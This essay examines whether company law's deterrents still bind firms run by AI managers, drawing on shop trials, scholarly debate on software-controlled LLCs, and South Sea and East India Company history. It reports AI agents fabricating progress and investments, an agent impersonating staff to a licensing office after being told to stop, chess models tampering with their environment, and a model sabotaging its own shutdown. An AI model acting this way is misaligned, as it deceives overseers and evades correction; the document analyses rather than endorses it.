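# Do the controls on companies still work when the managers are AI?

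## How companies are held to the law, and what it means for an AI to manage one

A company is an organisation that the law treats as a person, separate from the people who own and run it. When a company breaks the law, courts and regulators can penalise the company or the individuals who made its decisions. Since 2025 the founders of several small businesses have handed daily decisions to AI systems. An AI system cannot be imprisoned and, under current law, cannot own property. Whether the existing controls still work under an AI manager depends on how much they relied on penalties for the company and how much they relied on the people in charge.

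### Owners, directors and officers

Legal personality is the status that lets a company own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. In an invented example, four neighbours each put £25,000 into a bakery, Mill Lane Bread Ltd, and receive shares, which makes them its shareholders, or owners. They elect two directors, who form the board. The board sets the bakery's general course and appoints its officers, the executives who run it day to day. The main officer is the chief executive, Ruth. She buys the flour, hires the bakers and signs the lease, but the lease, the ovens and the debts belong to the bakery. If Ruth leaves, or if all four neighbours sell their shares, the bakery's contracts remain in force.

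Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they put in, so its creditors cannot take their other property. Suppose Mill Lane sells a loaf with undeclared nuts in it, a customer nearly dies, and a court awards her £300,000. The bakery's ovens and cash are worth £80,000. She collects at most that amount, the bakery closes, and each neighbour loses £25,000 but keeps the house. The rule makes it safe to invest in a business that someone else runs, but it leaves some of the harm with the victim. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when, like the bakery, it owns too little to pay what the court orders.

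The money is the neighbours', but owners give managers like Ruth discretion because instructions can't anticipate everything. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a manager ordered to buy raw materials at a set price, who must then pass up the saving when the market falls. Discretion is risky because Ruth spends other people's money and knows more about the bakery than anyone who watches her. The shareholders see accounts once a year, and a food inspector visits twice a year. Only Ruth knows that the labelling machine misprints, that repairing it would cost £8,000, and that she would probably lose her bonus as a result.

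The shareholders need protection from a manager who serves herself. The public also needs protection from her, and sometimes from the shareholders, who may benefit from skipping the repair. They keep the savings if nothing goes wrong, and limited liability caps their loss if there is an accident.

Company law protects shareholders partly through duties of loyalty and care, which oblige managers to put the company's interests before their own and to take reasonable care over decisions. Fagan expects these duties to matter less as automation advances, because a company that runs on rules a machine can compute leaves little judgement for the duties to govern. He is probably right about the kind of business he has in mind, such as a newsletter that software compiles, sends out and charges for with nobody overseeing it. His reasoning does not extend to an AI system that picks suppliers, sets prices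 and hires staff, because that system exercises the same discretion that made the duties necessary.

### Penalties on the company and personal penalties

A penalty on the company falls on Mill Lane itself, and may be a fine, a damages award, seizure of its assets, loss of its licence, or dissolution, which ends its legal existence. A personal penalty falls on an individual manager, and may be prison, a fine or damages she must pay herself, or disqualification from running companies. A £50,000 fine on the bakery costs the neighbours money, but it changes Ruth's conduct only if she expects the board to cut her pay or dismiss her for it. A prison sentence affects her whatever the board thinks. The fine also can't take more than the bakery owns, a limit that doesn't apply to a prison term.

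Six traits of human managers give these controls much of their grip:

- Managers die, so no one person's hold on a company lasts for ever.
- They have savings and houses, and a court can make them pay.
- They fear prison.
- They care for their reputation, and disgrace hurts even where no court acts.
- They need staff to carry out their orders, and staff can refuse or go to the authorities.
- Boards, shareholders or courts can remove them from office.

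An AI manager still has some of the six. Its owner can switch it off, and a shop still needs somebody to stack the shelves. How much the AI lacks depends largely on how far it has taken over.

### Four degrees of AI management

In the mildest case, the AI only advises. Ruth asks it which flour to buy and then decides for herself, and her legal position does not change.

The position is more awkward when the AI decides and a human signs. The system draws up the orders, the rota and the prices, and Ruth approves perhaps forty of them a day, with little time to read any. She still faces personal penalties for decisions that she did not in substance make. An outsider will find it hard to tell whether her signature is a real check or a formality.

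In the next case, the AI makes the decisions under a human or corporate owner. Nobody signs off on its decisions, but the four neighbours, or a parent company, own the bakery and can replace the system or shut it down. In the last, the company may have no human controlling it. The law professor Lynn LoPucki calls such a company an algorithmic entity.

From here on, "AI-managed company" means a company in which an AI system makes the day-to-day decisions, whether or not a human owns the company or is registered as its administrator. The term covers every arrangement above except the one in which the AI only advises.

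### Bayern's argument: software in control of a company

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American statutes already let software control a company with no human behind it. A companies bill in Argentina and a draft bill in Delaware, both from 2026, would provide for companies that operate without employees or under an AI agent.

His vehicle is the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form whose owners go by the name of members and whose internal rules come largely from a contract, the operating agreement. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) Bayern restates the technique in four steps:

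1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment and the intellectual property behind that system.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves an LLC with no members.

Software then directs the company that remains, which can own property, make contracts and go to court. Bayern claims only this limited legal capacity for the software, not constitutional rights. He thinks the software could be as simple as an algorithmic escrow agent, which holds money until both sides of a deal have performed. It would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that does not answer a lawsuit loses by default, but the founder could put one on retainer before leaving.

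Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on this point, disputes the last step, arguing that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. Bayern replies that the founder can avoid the question by creating two LLCs controlled by software, making each a member of the other, and then leaving both. Each company then has a member, but neither has a human one. Corporation statutes such as Delaware's stop shares held in this circular way from voting, but Bayern finds no such bar in the typical LLC statute.

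Another route is to keep human members but write an operating agreement that makes the software's control the default and requires so many consents for any change that, in practice, nobody can make one. Bayern calls these hurdles "vetogates", a term from political science, and points out that small companies already fall into deadlock through clauses of this kind, sometimes by accident.

Bayern's argument works only if some court accepts it. One state's courts would probably be enough, since American states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state that chartered it. Bayern concedes that legislatures could repeal the provisions he relies on. Even under his argument, the LLC must still obey regulations, and the state can still seek to dissolve it. A memberless LLC can therefore be penalized like any other, but there is nobody inside it to penalize personally.

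### AI-run businesses by late 2026

In practice, AI management is far less advanced. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, for his podcast *Shell Game* and filled nearly every post with AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little supervision. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes an agent called Kyle that shared the post of chief executive with Ratliff, and others in charge of technology, sales and personnel. The agents designed a logo and built a website, according to Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025). Within three months they also produced a working prototype of an app that browses the web for people who are putting off work. By May 2026 the app had some users, but the company had earned nothing.

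Ratliff found that he had more work to do. The agents rarely kept a task going unless he prompted them, and he had to check whatever they reported because he estimated that a tenth of it was made up. The technology chief once announced a 40% improvement in mobile performance when no development work had taken place. Kyle claimed a seven-figure investment that did not exist. Such claims then stayed in the agent's memory as fact. False reports are a bigger problem for holding a company to the law than the missing revenue, because shareholders and inspectors depend heavily on what managers tell them.

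Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a longer trial with Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses. In Project Vend, a version of Claude named Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money in the first phase, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job. The second phase added newer models, better tools and a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) records that loss-making weeks then largely disappeared, though perhaps in spite of Cash. A simple checklist for new orders helped more than Cash did. Claudius often asked Cash for permission to treat customers leniently, and Cash granted these requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

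Humans at Project Vend approved the purchases, stocked the fridges and delivered the goods. They also caught legal problems that the AI agents, Claudius and Cash, had missed. Both agents were ready to lock in a price for January's onions until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also tried to recruit a security guard at $10 an hour, well under California's minimum wage, and dropped the idea when another colleague objected. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, after which it went bankrupt.

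In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop had $100,000, a corporate card, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and two human employees. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed about twenty applicants by video call with the camera off. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, citing Time, reports that the balance had fallen to $61,186 after five months.

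Humans took part in the dismissal in that headline both before and after Luna recommended it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts while Luna lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Staff at Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the policy and to assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended "parting ways", and the humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A separate monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab to breaches. Lukas Petersson, a founder of the lab, said that the lab would overrule an illegal or unethical decision.

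Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, manages nearly everything and human baristas make the coffee. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, by May 2026 the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on one-time setup costs. Trade had not picked up by November, when Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that most days brought fewer than ten purchases and that on many of those days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded sales.

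Some of Mona's mistakes were comic, such as ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, but one was serious. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees, apparently because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. The staff told it to stop, but it did the same again under another colleague's name. A human manager who impersonated colleagues to a public authority would risk their job and reputation, and might well have stopped at the first warning.

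The losses prove little about what AI managers will be able to do, because these are tiny businesses and Andon Labs runs them partly to find out what breaks. The legal arrangements are more informative. Every trial had a human or corporate owner, so none was close to Bayern's company without members. A human also made the final decision on the purchases at Project Vend and the dismissal at Andon Market, although Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026) and the lab promises organisations "without humans in the loop" in its entry with its investor, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*.

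Andon Market is a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns outright. Limited liability would ordinarily protect the lab from the shop's debts, but the lab chose to give up part of that protection by signing the lease and formally employing the workers itself, with guaranteed pay. If the subsidiary had signed everything, the landlord and the staff would probably have had a claim only against the shop's shrinking balance.

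## The case that companies are controlled through the people who run them

Andon Labs signed Andon Market's lease itself, so the people who run the lab have their own reasons to watch Luna. President Javier Milei of Argentina plans to allow companies in which nobody has such reasons. In June 2026 he announced in the Financial Times that his government would create "non-human corporations". AI agents would run these companies, which could have human shareholders but would not need them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper four days later that prison, the penalty executives fear most, means nothing to an AI (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*, 2026).

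### The argument in five steps

1. A company has no body and no feelings. A fine reduces what it owns, but the company itself does not mind.
2. A penalty therefore changes what a company does only if someone who makes its decisions, or can overrule them, expects to suffer from it.
3. Human managers do expect to suffer. They have interests outside the company, such as their liberty, their savings and their good name, and most of them value these above its profits.
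4. An AI manager has no such interests.
5. So when an AI makes the decisions and no human can overrule it, personal penalties have no target, and penalties on the company frighten nobody who decides what it does.

The conclusion is only about deterrence. If it is right, the prospect of having Mill Lane's ovens sold or the bakery closed would not lead an AI manager to repair the labelling machine beforehand. A court could still sell the ovens to compensate the customer who nearly died, and closing the bakery would still stop it selling mislabelled bread.

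One objection to the fourth step is that a designer could build an AI to treat fines as costs. Another, made by Milei, is that a company facing bankruptcy has reason to obey the law whoever runs it. The fifth step assumes that no human can overrule the AI, but Fagan thinks one nearly always can. Even a company without managers has shareholders. If the shareholder is another company, that company has its own managers, so responsibility still ends with people.

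Fagan is right about Andon Market, but Bayern's two LLCs own each other, so Fagan's chain of ownership never reaches a person there. Even when the chain does reach a person, that owner usually has less to fear than a human manager did. Ruth could lose years of her life, but if software replaces her, the largest stake any one person has in the repair is a neighbour's £25,000.

Lawyers outside this dispute accept much of the reasoning. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe the personal liability of officers as part of what makes the law enforceable against companies, and see no equivalent for an AI. They are promoting a registry that would tie every AI agent to an identified legal person, so they have an interest in showing that this gap exists, but their account of officers' liability is ordinary company law. They cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada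 argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, which was enough because human officers run the airline.

Some penalties also depend on how hard it is for the offender to take on a new identity, which *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls "identity friction". An AI agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" close one firm to escape its debts and open another. The table covers the case where an AI manages the company and no human owns it.

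| Remedy | Human trait it relies on | What removing the human takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | A manager has one life and fears losing years of it | The whole remedy, since there is nobody to hold |
| Personal fine or damages | She has savings and perhaps a house | The fear, and a second source of money for the victim |
| Disqualification | She has one name and one career | Most of the ban's effect, since a copy could take the same post under new credentials |
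| Disgrace | She cares what friends, relatives and colleagues think | The shame, though customers may still desert the company |
| Dismissal | She needs her salary and a good reference | The fear of losing the post, and perhaps anyone with the power to dismiss |
| Fine, damages or seizure of assets, imposed on the company | She expects a pay cut or dismissal if the company loses money | The link between the company's loss and the manager's own; the victim can still collect what the company has |
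| Loss of licence, or dissolution | Managers and staff lose their livelihoods | The fear of closure; the business still stops, unless a copy continues it through another company |
| Refusal or reporting by staff | Staff have consciences and fear for themselves | Little while people still do the work, and everything once machines do it |

### What LoPucki thinks the human adds

Bayern saw few dangers in a company controlled by software, because he thought an AI system could already do almost anything a company can by working through one willing human collaborator. LoPucki replies in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that even a willing collaborator has limits, and that an algorithmic entity would be more dangerous without one for three reasons.

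One is ruthlessness. LoPucki expects software to have no sympathy unless somebody programs it in, whereas virtually any human would refuse to go past some point. He was writing about programs that pursue an objective fixed in advance, and the language models that now run shops have often been too soft instead. Claudius, for instance, was too lenient with customers, though Mona repeatedly impersonated staff, which is closer to what LoPucki feared. We can't tell from a few small shops what such systems would do with more at stake.

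His second reason is that outsiders cannot deter such an entity in the usual ways. If a company with human controllers plans a crime, the state can threaten to imprison them. If the plan is lawful but abhorrent, their friends and relatives can make their lives unpleasant. People who plan an armed attack also risk being killed, while an algorithmic entity risks only the money it spends on the attack.

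LoPucki concludes that nobody can deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, as distinct from particular means of achieving them. Suppose its goal is profit and it can either dump its waste or treat it. If the fine for dumping is large enough, treatment becomes more profitable, and the software will treat the waste. No fine will make it give up profit, because it has nothing else to protect, whereas a human in the same business might quit to see her children grow up. Penalties can therefore do more than his phrase "cannot be deterred" suggests, since a goal that the company can pursue lawfully, such as selling bread, does not need deterring.

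The third reason is that software can be copied, and each copy can run its own company. When LoPucki wrote, Delaware would form a company within an hour for $1,000. If the same software runs three companies in three places and a court dissolves one, the other two stay in business. Copies can also move to more permissive jurisdictions. LoPucki imagines a copy in each of ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. On average, one copy survives. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

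A human who wanted ten such companies would have to recruit ten trustworthy managers or run all ten herself. Recruiting is slow and risky, and running them all would give a court grounds to treat them as one company.

LoPucki also expects some founders to set up companies with no human in charge on purpose, because there would be no one to punish. A founder could tell the software to maximise returns, transfer it to a company and give up control. If the software later directs a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended it, and would be left with the lesser charge of launching it recklessly.

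### Harari and Matthan on an AI chief executive

Harari (2026), in *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, the Italian translation of his Financial Times column, says human executives have a double nature. They want the company to succeed and fear its bankruptcy, but they care more about their own freedom and happiness. In a passage that La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* quotes at length, he says an AI chief executive would be a purely corporate being. He compares bankruptcy to death for such a being and presumes that it would do anything to avoid going bankrupt.

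He developed the point in a later interview with The Economist, which Ámbito's *Yuval Harari volvió a criticar la propuesta de Javier Milei* reports. He argued that many human chief executives would let their company go bankrupt rather than break the law to save it and risk twenty years in prison.

This is the most useful part of his case, because penalties on a company are weakest when it is failing. Mill Lane already owes its injured customer more than it can pay, so a further fine would change nothing for it. If Ruth is tempted to hide the remaining cash, only her conscience or her fear for herself holds her back.

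Harari cites a chess experiment as evidence that AI systems will break rules to win. Palisade Research, a non-profit, set models from OpenAI and DeepSeek against a powerful chess program. When the models were losing, they often cheated by tampering with the game's environment. The result supports his claim that a system may pursue its goal by forbidden means, but it offers little evidence about how penalties would affect cheating, since Harari describes no penalty for it.

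Harari's conclusion is narrower than his headline. He told The Economist that supervised AI is acceptable and that what matters is whether a human is ultimately responsible. He would presumably object less to Andon Market than to a company with no owner.

Rahul Matthan, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, argued in Mint in July 2026 that limited liability succeeded because it protected shareholders but left the people in charge exposed to disgrace, bankruptcy and jail. He says executives who fear these outcomes keep the company within the law for their own sakes. A fine deters because people with a stake in the company feel it, and dissolution deters because it puts people out of work. An AI with no sense of ownership, he writes, would feel nothing if a court seized the company's assets.

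Harari and Matthan both expect prison to fail as a control on AI managers. But Harari thinks an AI manager would fear the company's death above everything, while Matthan thinks it would not care whether the company survives. The threat of dissolution would be powerful if Harari is right, though dangerous to use against a company already close to failure, and would have no effect if Matthan is right.

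Matthan cites evidence against his own view, a 2025 study in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged instructions for its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. He dismisses it because he thinks such behaviour comes from the incentives developers set in training, not from an innate drive. But a threat can work on an acquired tendency as well as on an innate one. A better reason to doubt this evidence is that nobody has shown that the tendency is stable enough for a court to rely on.

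Both writers also appeal to the chartered trading companies. Harari cites the Dutch East India Company, which burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and built Batavia in its place, and Matthan cites the proceedings against Robert Clive and Warren Hastings of the British East India Company. La Nación's *Milei, Harari y las ficciones que construyeron el mundo* calls Harari's comparison an anachronism. It argues that the Dutch company burned the port because it operated in an imperial world where conquest was a legitimate business, not because of limited liability. A simpler difficulty is that personal penalties restrain managers only where somebody is willing to impose them. The men who burned Jayakarta had bodies, savings and reputations to lose, and these did not stop them.

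### Institutions that need people

Fear of punishment is only part of the restraint that people provide. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thought. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The paper treats the need for human labour and thought as more important than deliberate steering, and as easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

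The economic example for this argument is the United States, where pay for labour accounts for about 60% of GDP and consumer spending for about 70%. People spend what they earn from work on things they want, so companies do well by supplying those things. If AI does the work, the money no longer flows mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to serve them. Replacing workers with AI also removes a check inside the company. A harmful business may now have trouble recruiting, and a strike can halt it, but such a business could easily find capable AI workers.

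Kulveit and colleagues also explain why firms that are not trying to escape the law might remove their human managers. If AI makes faster and better decisions about investment and supply, a company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that does not.

Dependence on human labour gave people only limited protection in the past. Slave plantations depended entirely on the people they brutalised. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done abhorrent things while relying on human labour, and claim only that a system which fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses. The threat of eventual collapse is too distant to protect a bakery's customers.

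*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar argument formally, assuming that humans and AI both gain from trade. As the AI stops depending on humans, its gains from trading with them fall to zero, and it loses its reason to maintain institutions that protect them. The paper compares this to American farms, which got rid of most of their horses and mules once they had tractors. It acknowledges that laws would still protect people if they remained binding after AI no longer needed humans. Present AI-managed businesses are far from that independence, since they need banks, landlords and customers, who can all refuse to deal with them.

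### What happens to managers who get caught

Matthan offers no data for his claim that fear keeps managers honest. The best-known evidence on what they have to fear is *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, which tracked all 2,206 people whom American authorities identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions for false financial reporting between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of those had been fired. They were more likely to be fired when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. Many also paid fines, lost money on their own shares or faced restrictions on later employment. About 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, with prison sentences averaging 4.3 years.

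These figures show that people face severe personal consequences once the authorities name them. They do not measure how many managers stayed honest as a result, and they exclude anyone the authorities never caught.

The consequences are milder lower down the hierarchy. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the disciplinary records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About half of the advisers with recorded misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of those who did found another in the industry within a year.

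Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson tested the deterrent effect more directly in *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996). They gave business students short scenarios about price-fixing, bribery, falsified sales figures and illegal emissions, varied the details, and asked how likely the students would be to do the same. Students with strong moral objections barely weighed the costs and benefits. Those with weak objections responded to threats of legal punishment and of disgrace.

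Students' answers about imaginary companies are a poor guide to what executives do under pressure. Still, the study suggests that conscience accounts for much of the compliance that the five-step argument attributes to fear. If so, an AI manager would need substitutes for both conscience and fear, and penalties could at best replace fear.

A wider review, *What Works?* (2016) by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, gives less support to punishment on its own. It pooled studies of corporate crime and found mixed results for single measures, including punitive sanctions, but a clearer effect for combinations of measures. Matthan therefore goes too far in saying that human judgement inside the company is the only brake anyone has found.

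### The objection that executives are rarely punished anyway

If human managers seldom face punishment, replacing them with AI removes little control over companies. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* made this argument in reply to LoPucki in 2018. The article expressed doubt that any government was willing to bring to justice the people nominally in charge of lawbreaking companies, and concluded that the immunity LoPucki feared was "basically already in place".

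American figures give the objection some support. Brandon Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) examined agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors held back charges against a company, usually in return for payments and reforms. Prosecutors charged no individual in about two-thirds of these cases. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research centre at Syracuse University, found that federal white-collar prosecutions roughly halved in the decade to 2021. Its count includes many small frauds as well as offences by executives, so it is better evidence of the general trend than of a chief executive's risk of prosecution.

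Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of companies. Investors in the English East India Company at first put money into funds that lasted for one or more voyages. A charter of 1657 made the fund permanent. Directors then controlled it, and the stockholders could no longer overrule them. Watson argues that boards have served the company's capital ever since, rather than any particular people, and that this leaves little room for conscience even when every director is human. On this view, AI in the boardroom might be only "a final small step".

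Watson's history is more relevant to directors' consciences than to their fear of punishment. A director who sets aside her moral views at work can still be imprisoned, and the charter of 1657 did not change that. Watson's account weakens LoPucki's contrast between ruthless software and humans who refuse to do some things, but it does not weaken the third step of the argument.

The usual answer to Boing Boing is that an unlikely punishment can deter people if it is severe enough. Suppose Ruth would lose a £4,000 bonus by repairing the labelling machine, and thinks she has a 1% chance of going to prison if she doesn't repair it. If she would pay £500,000 to stay out of prison, that risk is as bad for her as losing £5,000, which is more than the bonus, so she repairs the machine.

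People do not reliably reason this way. Daniel Nagin's review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), finds that the likelihood of being caught deters people far more than the length of the sentence. Ruth may treat a one-in-a-hundred chance of being caught as zero.

Dismissal supports the reply better than prison does. In the study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, more than three times as many people lost their jobs as faced criminal penalties, so a count of prosecutions understates what a manager risks. A government that thinks too few executives go to prison can also charge more of them, but only if the company has human managers or owners to charge.

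## How Parliament dealt with the South Sea Company and the East India Company

Matthan wrote in Mint that Britain brought the East India Company under control by pursuing the men who ran it, and that Parliament took away the company's powers when this was not enough. If pursuing individuals was mainly what worked, a government that allows AI managers gives up its most effective control over companies. But a legislature could control an AI-managed company in much the same way if the statutes removing the company's powers were mainly responsible.

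Parliament had faced the same choice half a century before Clive, when the South Sea Company collapsed. It could take money, liberty or office from the managers, or change the company's capital, powers or supervision.

### The South Sea Company, 1720 to 1721

The South Sea Company began in 1711 by taking on nearly £10 million of government debt, in return for 6% interest and a monopoly of British trade with Spanish America. The trade was never large. In 1720 the company offered to take over almost £31 million of public debt. The government's creditors would exchange their claims for South Sea shares, and the higher the share price, the fewer shares the company had to give them.

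The directors therefore pushed the price up. Econlib's *The South-Sea Bubble*, a chapter from Charles Mackay's Victorian history of financial manias, describes how they spread rumours that Spain would open its colonies, promised a 10% dividend and lent about £11 million to shareholders against their shares. They also bribed ministers. Before Parliament had approved the scheme, the company recorded sales of £574,500 of stock that did not exist. The pretended buyers paid nothing, collected the difference in cash if the price rose, and owed nothing if it fell. Mackay tended to embellish, but this part of his account follows the report of a Commons committee.

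South Sea Company shares rose from about £120 in January 1720 to around £1,000 by August, then collapsed. The University of Nottingham's *Going bust!* (2011) counts 462 members of the Commons and 112 peers among the buyers. Many of those who judged the directors had therefore bought the company's shares themselves.

No existing law covered what the directors had done. Lord Molesworth told the Commons that the Romans had no law against killing one's father until somebody did it, and then sewed the culprit into a sack and threw him into the Tiber. He said he would be satisfied to see the directors treated the same way. Parliament instead barred them from leaving the country for a year, made them declare their property on oath, and in July 1721 passed an Act that confiscated most of it and banned them from public office and Parliament.

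The Act covered 33 directors and officers. The estates they declared under oath, as listed in British History Online's *First Parliament of George I*, add up to about £2.02 million, of which the Commons let them keep about £354,600, or roughly 17.5%. One member proposed leaving each man an eighth of his estate. Others objected that this would be too generous to the richest, who were also the guiltiest, and too harsh on men whose only fault was failing to dissent. The Commons therefore decided each man's sum separately. Sir John Blunt, the chief planner, kept £5,000 of £183,000, while Sir Jacob Jacobson, who had taken little part, kept £11,000 of £11,481.

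A committee had first allowed Blunt only £1,000. Members who wanted to give him more pointed out that he had told the investigators more than any other director had. Robert Knight, the company's cashier, had fled abroad with its books, so a frightened director willing to talk was valuable to the investigators.

The historian Edward Gibbon, whose grandfather was one of the 33, complained that Parliament had punished the men for acts that were not offences when they committed them, and had refused to hear their lawyers. He also objected that members joked about leaving a man a shilling and treated gossip as evidence. He believed that one man lost his fortune for boasting that his horses could eat gold. Gibbon admitted that he was not impartial, but the record of the debates supports much of what he said. His grandfather kept £10,000 of his £106,500 and, according to Gibbon, made a second fortune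 in sixteen years.

The politicians who had taken the company's bribes mostly fared better. The Commons cleared the Earl of Sunderland by 233 votes to 172, partly because his fall might have brought in a Tory government, and cleared Charles Stanhope, a Treasury official, by three votes. But it expelled John Aislabie, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and sent him to the Tower.

Parliament left the South Sea Company in business. According to Econlib, the company held £13.3 million of its own stock, and Parliament made it distribute more than £8 million to shareholders and subscribers. Parliament also released people who had borrowed against their shares if they repaid a tenth of the loan, so the company recovered only £1.1 million of the £11 million it had lent. Trustees sold the directors' property for the company's benefit. A December 1724 notice in The Gazette advertises an auction of several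 of the directors' estates, held in the company's own hall. *An account of what South Sea stock and South Sea annuities*, which the company probably produced in about 1733, shows that it was still accounting for the proceeds then. The company lasted until 1853.

The directors' estates yielded about £1.67 million, while the company gave up stock with a face value of over £8 million and wrote off nearly £10 million in loans. Most of the relief therefore came through the company, even though the stock was worth less than its face value and existing shareholders who received shares already owned part of what they were given. If software had run the scheme, Parliament could still have ordered the company to provide this relief, but it could not have taken the planners' profits or bargained with one of them for information.

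### Clive's inquiry and the Act of 1773

The East India Company received its charter in 1600 and was mainly a trading business for its first 150 years. Robert Clive won control of Bengal for it at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, then installed a new ruler, who gave him enormous presents. By 1765 the company was collecting Bengal's taxes. It kept collecting them during the famine that followed the failed rains of 1769. Matthan says the famine killed an estimated 10 million people, though some historians put the toll far lower.

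In 1772 the East India Company ran short of cash and asked the government for a loan. A Commons committee under John Burgoyne, a general and politician, was already examining how the company's officials had made their fortunes. In May 1773 Burgoyne asked the Commons to condemn Robert Clive. Members agreed that Clive had received £234,000 but struck out the words that blamed him for it, and then resolved that he had rendered "great and meritorious services" to his country. Clive kept his fortune. He died the next year, probably by suicide. People have often blamed the inquiry, but he had suffered from depression and painful illness for most of his life.

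A few weeks after the vote on Clive, Parliament passed the Regulating Act, which created a royal court in Calcutta and a governor-general and council of four in Bengal, with some authority over the company's other Indian territories. The Act also required the directors in London to show ministers their correspondence about revenue and war. Shareholders had previously elected all 24 directors every April. The *Alphabetical List of Directors of the United Company of Merchants of England* explains that under the Act they elected six a year for four-year terms. This made it harder for men back from India to buy up votes and take over the board. A separate Act lent the company £1.4 million and capped its dividend until it had repaid the money.

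The Regulating Act also forbade individual officials to accept presents and made those who did forfeit double the value. But most of its clauses dealt with who would make decisions and who would see the papers.

The new council worked badly. The governor-general had a casting vote but no veto, so three councillors could overrule him, and three of them did so for about two years.

### Pitt's India Act and the trial of Warren Hastings

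Parliament tried again in 1784 with Pitt's India Act, which set up a Board of Control of ministers and other members of the government. The board could read the company's orders on government, war and revenue and change them before they went to India. The company kept its trade and its right to appoint staff. The Act also created a special court to try officials for crimes committed in India, but the court appears never to have tried anyone.

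Instead the Commons impeached Warren Hastings, governor-general until 1785. In an impeachment, the Commons prosecutes an office-holder and the Lords judge the case. Philip Francis was one of the councillors who had opposed Hastings. Hastings had shot him in a duel in 1780, and Francis had gone home to campaign against him. Francis supplied many of the accusations, and Edmund Burke led the prosecution.

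The Commons brought twenty articles of impeachment against Hastings in 1787. The main ones accused him of extorting money from Raja Chait Singh of Benares and driving the raja from power, helping to seize the treasure of two noblewomen of Awadh, taking presents, and awarding corrupt contracts.

Hastings's trial opened in February 1788 and ended in April 1795. By then a third of the Lords at the opening had died, and only 29 had heard enough of the evidence to vote. They acquitted Hastings on every charge, and no charge drew more than six guilty votes. Two witnesses had badly damaged the prosecution's case. Lord Cornwallis, Hastings's successor, vouched for his character, and the former accountant general of Bengal denied that Hastings had amassed illicit money.

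Hastings's defence cost about £71,000 and left him about £70,000 in debt, so the trial was a heavy penalty even without a conviction. But the company lent him £50,000 and gave him a pension of £4,000 a year. Personal penalties deter managers much less when the company can reimburse them, because a governor-general who saw how Hastings was treated could expect the same help if he served the company well.

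### From trading company to Crown rule

Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its monopoly of trade with China in 1833, when it also made the company give up trading altogether. These were the most drastic changes to the company's business so far. Parliament made them because merchants and manufacturers outside London wanted the trade for themselves and free trade had won many supporters in Parliament, not to punish the company. Shareholders did well out of the 1833 settlement, which guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year from Indian taxes.

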